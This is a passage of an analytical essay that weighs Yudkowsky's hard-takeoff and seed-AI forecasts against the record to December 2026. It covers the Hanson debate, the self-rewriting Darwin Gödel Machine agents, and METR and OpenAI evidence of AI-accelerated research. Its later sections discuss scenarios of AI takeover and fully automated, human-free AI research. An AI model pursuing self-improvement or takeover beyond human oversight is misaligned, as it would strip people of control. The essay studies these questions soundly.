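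Researchers later turned this into an explicit condition. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), consider AIs that do all the research on AI software while their hardware stays fixed. They define *r* as the number of times the software's efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below 1.

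Each doubling of efficiency gives the AIs twice as much research capacity, but the remaining problems are harder. The next doubling takes 2 to the power 1/*r* times as much effort as the last. Dividing that factor by 2, because capacity has doubled, gives the time the next doubling takes relative to the last. If the first doubling takes 12 months and *r* stays constant, the results are as follows.

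| *r* | Months for the first three doublings | Time for all doublings together |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12, 24, 48 | No limit |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12 | No limit |
| 1.1 | 12, 11.3, 10.6 | About 16 years |
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6 | About 3.4 years |
| No increase in difficulty | 12, 6, 3 | 2 years |

Yudkowsky's 1996 calculation corresponds to the last and most favourable row. No real system could double its efficiency infinitely many times, so the totals show only how quickly it would approach whatever limit stopped it. A hard takeoff in the August 2001 sense needs only enough doublings to pass people by a clear margin. The table also assumes that research speeds up in proportion to the AIs' capacity. If they have to wait for experiments, they will gain less.

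### Dates and builders

The dates Yudkowsky gave around this time included both targets and forecasts. *The Plan to Singularity* proposed finishing a seed AI by 2010, and preferably by 2005, a target he said was "not the most likely date". He chose it so that AI would arrive before nanotechnology, which he expected to give people weapons capable of wiping out humanity. In an essay he last revised in 1999, he had guessed that nanotechnology would arrive no later than 2010. In a forecast for AI that same year, he called 2020 the "most realistic estimate".

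Yudkowsky first hoped to create an open-source industry that would begin with programming tools, such as a debugger that partly understood what a program was for. Computing made up half of all capital spending in the United States, so he thought companies would pay well for cheaper software and that their improvements would help develop the seed AI. The nonprofit at the centre of the industry would start with one or two full-time developers and grow to a couple of dozen staff. After July 2000, he planned to use a small private team instead.

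The best-known forecast, which is about this smaller project, is that the team's final-stage AI would "reach transhumanity" between 2005 and 2020, "probably around 2008 or 2010". Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, quotes it in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) and dates it to 2001. The website Boys Who Cried AI, which collects failed predictions, has a different version, in which the final stage of seed AI would be "going critical" in those years. Reaching transhumanity would be the end of takeoff and going critical its start, but the two dates would be nearly the same if takeoff lasted only hours.

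The first version begins "Our best guess", which sounds like the Institute describing its own project, so the forecast may well not come from GISAI. The next sentence calls the dates "only a guess" that depended heavily on funding, a qualification Garfinkel omits. According to a later remark attributed to Yudkowsky, the range was wide because he had started from his real guess, roughly 2008 to 2015, and moved both ends outwards until a date beyond them seemed unlikely.

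Yudkowsky partly mixed his targets with his predictions. In a 2001 version of *Staring into the Singularity*, he denied projecting a date at all. He had a target of 2005, which he thought he had a reasonable chance of meeting with $100 million a year, and the Institute hoped to finish in about 2008. The 2008 date was therefore both a goal and part of the Institute's forecast. The forecast was also surprisingly early for a project that had just switched from relying on an entire industry to relying on a small team. Yudkowsky had no working system to test his new belief that a small team would be enough.

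### Hanson's objection

Robin Hanson had challenged the idea before GISAI came out, in a September 1998 exchange on the Extropy list. He asked why an isolated AI should find a long run of easy, large improvements when other kinds of growth had not worked that way. He argued that people tend to make the easiest big improvements first, which offsets the advantage of becoming smarter. They also improve as part of an economy, in which many small contributions matter more than the occasional breakthrough.

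Yudkowsky replied that these comparisons all involved one thing improving another, whereas a seed AI would improve itself. He also disputed the history, arguing that modern humans had appeared suddenly and that AI research had consisted of a few real advances "in a vast wasteland of useless failures". His central argument was that each gain in intelligence either produces enough extra efficiency to sustain self-improvement or does not. He therefore expected a seed AI to move in sudden jumps separated by bottlenecks, after a long period in which people added computers and adjusted the code.

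Yudkowsky's either-or argument does not establish that there would be sudden jumps, which require *r* to be well above 1. Although *r* is unlikely to be exactly 1, a value just above 1 sustains the process and still leaves it slow, as the 16-year case shows. He also cited the behaviour of existing AI programs, but all of them had stopped improving, so they were evidence only for the bottlenecks.

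Hanson and Yudkowsky returned to the subject in late 2008 on their shared blog, Overcoming Bias. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* later collected their posts, with contributions from Carl Shulman and James Miller. The book begins with Hanson's "UberTool", an imaginary company that claims its tools are so good at making better tools that it will soon outgrow everyone else. Hanson asked what would persuade an investor to believe this. He then discussed Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, who had hoped his team would use its own inventions to invent still faster. The inventions were important, but other people adopted them, and the team never got far ahead of the rest of the industry.

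Hanson thought the world economy might one day double in months or even weeks, perhaps once people could run copies of human brains on computers. But he doubted that one project could grow that fast alone, because a project that trades with others and borrows their ideas also spreads its own. In 2001, Yudkowsky had treated how fast growth would be and whether one project would pull ahead as a single question. An AI could improve very quickly while its rivals kept up, and then no single system would end up with the "nearly absolute physical power" that he had imagined in *Creating Friendly AI*.

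Yudkowsky answered that a small change in design could outweigh any amount of accumulated knowledge. Chimpanzees have brains much like ours, he pointed out, yet they don't outperform people in any branch of science. He pictured a programming team with a few deep insights working in a basement to build an AI that would then reprogram itself. According to *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, when Hanson pressed him, Yudkowsky said that economic output might plausibly grow by twenty orders of magnitude in little more than a week once the AI had nanotechnology. Garfinkel considers the justifications for this very weak. One was that the human genome fits into less than a gigabyte, a point Yudkowsky had already made in LOGI. The size of the genome limits how much design evolution could have put into a newborn brain, but not how much that brain must learn or how much computing power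 would be needed to match it.

The chimpanzee example is better evidence, but it also supports Hanson. Human brains made science possible, but people took tens of thousands of years to produce it, and they did so by sharing what they learned across whole societies. Yudkowsky's best response was that an AI could copy skills from one system to another instead of waiting for generations of students to learn them. A single project might then do what had taken people a civilisation, if it could also generate enough new knowledge by itself.

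Yudkowsky's 2013 *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* reframed the problem around the return on "cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much additional ability a system gains by using its existing ability to improve itself. He argued that these returns had not fallen sharply up to the human level, because brains kept growing during human evolution without needing ever greater pressure from natural selection. He treated this as evidence about the returns but considered their size an open question.

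Yudkowsky still believed that improvements could feed back into the improver, that machines had large advantages over brains, and that nothing special would stop them at the human level. He still thought a single project might get far ahead of everyone else. He had abandoned the five-level design as the way to build such a machine, and he no longer offered a timetable. In 2021 he called naming particular years "a cognitively harmful sort of activity".

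## The takeoff forecast against the record to December 2026

The dates Yudkowsky gave for a hard takeoff passed without one. He also forecast who would build the AI, how it would improve itself and how fast, and some of those claims have not yet been settled.

| Claim | What Yudkowsky expected | What had happened by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010 | No takeoff by 2020 or since |
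| Builder | A small private team | Large companies lead, with vast computing power |
| Means | An AI understands its own program and rewrites it | AI agents help people train the next model |
| Starting level | Broadly human thinking, but well short of human ability overall | Undecided, since AI still lags people in research judgement |
| Human help | None of any significance once takeoff starts | People still do essential parts of the research |
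| Speed | Days or hours | At one leading company, about twice the earlier pace |

The forecast was most clearly wrong about its date. Yudkowsky had said it depended on funding, and the Institute never came close to the $100 million a year he wanted. But companies that could afford far more were working on AI well before 2020, and none produced a takeoff either.

Yudkowsky was also wrong about who would try to build seed AI. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that the AI company Anthropic has committed to spending $895.4 billion on computing power, nearly nine thousand times the yearly budget Yudkowsky had hoped for. The aim has changed less than the scale of spending. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's stock-market filing as a business plan built on recursive self-improvement,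 which Anthropic calls "closing the loop".

### What an AI can rewrite

The closest experiment to Yudkowsky's self-rewriting program is the *Darwin Gödel Machine*, from researchers at the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute and the company Sakana AI. They began with a single coding agent, a language model with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. In each round, a selection program picked an agent from an archive of versions, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The chosen agent read the logs of its own test results, proposed a new feature and wrote it into its own code. The new version then took a coding test and entered the archive if it could still edit code.

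Raising the score on SWE-bench from 20% to 50% took 80 rounds. By then the best agent had an editing tool that could change a few lines instead of replacing a whole file. It also made several attempts at each task and had a model pick the best one. The improvements carried over to a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 19% with the original agent's code and 59.5% with the evolved code.

The researchers also ran a version in which the original agent made every modification, and gains in that version tapered off quickly. Progress lasted longer when the gains fed back into the system making the changes. This small test supports the distinction Yudkowsky drew in LOGI between weak and strong self-improvement.

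However, the agents could not alter the language model they ran on, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, or the rules for choosing parents and keeping the archive. The researchers left retraining the model to future work because it needs so much computing power. Even without retraining, one run took about two weeks. The best agent still fell short of the best commercial ones. Later systems have refined the method. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search with a measure based on all of an agent's descendants, and Live-SWE-Agent changes its own tools while it works on a task.

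AI companies change the underlying model by training a successor on data, with an existing model helping people write the training code and run experiments. In Yudkowsky's plan, an AI would instead improve itself because it understood its own design. A present-day model can help produce a better successor even though nobody, including the model, understands in much detail how either one works.

*Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who distinguishes two versions of recursive self-improvement. In the "maximalist" version, an AI designs its own successor without people. In the "prosaic" version, AI gives the companies that build it a compounding gain in productivity. Yudkowsky forecast the maximalist version, but the recent measurements are of the prosaic one.

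### How much faster AI research has become

The most thorough measurement is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use.

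METR's main estimate uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many tests on one scale. METR compared the index's rate of increase since October 2025 with its rate between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the newer rate was 1.9 times the older one (95% confidence interval 1.5–2.8). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

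METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Taken literally, that means AI supplied about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and progress without it would have run at about 1.2 times the old rate. AI would then be speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.6. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

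However, Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. Mowshowitz thinks the public models alone could fit a single jump followed by progress at the old pace, but that the unreleased internal models rule this out.

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Changes in training methods are harder to rule out. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* links an earlier speed-up to the arrival of reasoning models, which were trained with more reinforcement learning, or training by reward. One of its four measures, a coding test that allows five submissions and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Recent training had not focused on those conditions. METR's baseline period already includes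 the first reasoning models, so their arrival can't explain everything that came later. But test scores may still rise faster than ability at work that developers don't train for.

A takeoff also requires the pace of progress to keep rising, not just to double. If it stayed at double, each ten years' worth of progress at the old pace would take five years. Ajeya Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year "if acceleration compounds". The result depends on that condition, which in Eth and Davidson's terms requires *r* to be above 1. METR's 1.9 is not an estimate of *r*, because *r* describes what happens when hardware stays fixed and Anthropic's hardware has been growing.

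Anthropic redacted much of the most useful evidence, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, saying the information could speed up its competitors. METR saw this material and found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but outsiders can't check that judgement.

Anthropic has its own threshold for this kind of acceleration. Cotra explains that it is met when the company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and automation is a plausible cause. In August, Anthropic wrote publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version put its central estimate just below two, and that METR derived 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR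 agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold already.

In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded on 6 November that the company seemed to have already crossed it.

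On 22 November, OpenAI released a different kind of evidence, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, in which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), disclosed how well the company's base models predict text. The measure, log-perplexity, falls as a model assigns a higher probability to the text that comes next. OpenAI calculated it on some of its own code that it had kept out of the training data. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and an unreleased model 0.732. Pachocki wrote that a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and that people should expect further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68.

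In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the scores of OpenAI's models. The score fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Going from 0.732 to 0.70 takes two and a half months at the newer rate, compared with nearly a year and a half at the old one.

This record avoids some of the problems with METR's index, because a model can't lower its score by reasoning for longer. But it doesn't identify the cause of the change. Bigger training runs, better data and AI-assisted research could all produce a faster fall, and only a few models come after the break. The record therefore doesn't show that AI has made OpenAI's researchers seven times as productive. There is some evidence that AI helped. *OpenAI首席科学家称深度学习研究或于2027年前后出现「雪崩式」加速* (2026), from the Chinese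 technology site 虎嗅网, reports that OpenAI's coding agent contributed to insights about pretraining. It also gives OpenAI's figures for tasks of two to four hours, of which agents completed 23% without help in March and 46% in October.

### What people still do

By the August 2001 definition, a hard takeoff has not begun, because the current process would stall without people's help. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, says "We are not there yet" about "recursive self-improvement", its term for an AI that can design and develop its own successor autonomously.

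The same piece reports that Anthropic's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. That doesn't make research eight times as fast. If coding used to take half the time on a project and now goes eight times as fast, while everything else takes as long as before, the project takes 56% of its original time. That is a speedup of only about 1.8 times. The extra code may also be worth less than the code engineers would have written first.

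Much of what remains is judgement. In November, METR updated its measure of the length of task that models can complete, judged by how long the task takes a person. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents the new results. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse at open-ended work. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can reward a model for a correct proof or a working program, but they may have to wait months to learn whether it chose a good research direction.

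Yudkowsky claimed that takeoff would start "significantly before" an AI matched people overall. Models have conversed, planned and programmed in a broadly human way for several years, and they now outperform most people at much technical work, but no takeoff has followed. His claim could still prove true, because AI has not matched people at everything. But he expected programming to matter most, and AI became very good at it while research still depended on people for other things. This lends some support to Hall's objection that a system might need more than human ability before it could improve itself unaided.

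Cunningham quotes three milestones that Cotra has proposed for the automation of a field. A field reaches "adequacy" when AIs can just barely keep it going without people. It reaches "parity" when removing the AIs would slow progress more than removing all the people would, and "supremacy" when removing the people would speed progress up. A hard takeoff requires at least adequacy in AI research. It could begin at adequacy, well before supremacy, if the AIs' slow early progress were enough to make them better researchers.

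### Gradual progress or a step still to come

Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* defines the gradual view in measurable terms. In a slow takeoff, world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within one year. In a fast takeoff, the one-year doubling comes first. Doubling in four years requires average growth of 19% a year. In 2008, Hanson put the usual doubling time at about 15 years, which is growth of less than 5% a year. The world economy has not come near either kind of doubling, so the dispute is undecided by this criterion.

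A takeoff that Christiano calls "slow" could still feel very fast. If output grew by 5%, 10%, 20% and then 50% in successive years, it would slightly more than double in four years. Christiano would count this as a slow takeoff even if output doubled again in the following year.

The record so far fits the gradual view better. AI became a large business long before it could do research alone, and Rijo puts Anthropic's revenue at $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The feedback also began while people were still doing much of the work. Yudkowsky had allowed for a weak early phase of self-improvement, so this doesn't refute him. But the phase has gone on for some time at more than one company, which counts against his forecast of a single project that leaves everyone behind within hours.

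There is a good argument that the decisive step is still ahead. If people do a tenth of the work and can't go any faster, even infinitely fast AI can speed up the whole process only tenfold. Once AI takes over that last tenth, the limit disappears. Years of smooth progress with people involved might therefore be a poor guide to what happens without them, although they are more informative about the delays that would remain, because an AI would still have to wait for experiments and training runs. A takeoff within hours would need large improvements that don't involve training a new model from scratch, and the Darwin Gödel Machine took two weeks to improve only its tools.

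Forecasters have moved towards an early date. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that many people reconsidered their timelines after METR's assessment, including the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. Mowshowitz had already judged that the measured acceleration was several months ahead of that scenario. He also quotes Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, who extrapolated Anthropic's internal data on automation. If that trend continued, Anthropic's model Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, and the research could be almost fully automated by the end of that year. Todd's estimate relies on data from the company METR studied, so it adds little independent support to METR's findings.

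Christiano has also changed his view. According to Mowshowitz, he now expects very rapid progress very soon, thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months, and wants a pause. If such progress also doubled world output within a year or two, there would be no time for a four-year doubling first, so it would be a fast takeoff by Christiano's 2018 criterion.

Yudkowsky's warning no longer depends on a date or on a takeoff within hours. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Soares treat the outcome of building superintelligence as much easier to predict than when or how it will be built. They argue that an AI far beyond human ability, built with anything like present methods, would kill everyone. That could be true whether the AI took days or years to reach that level. The missed dates of 2008 and 2020 are therefore evidence about his judgement in forecasting, but they do little to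 test his present claim.
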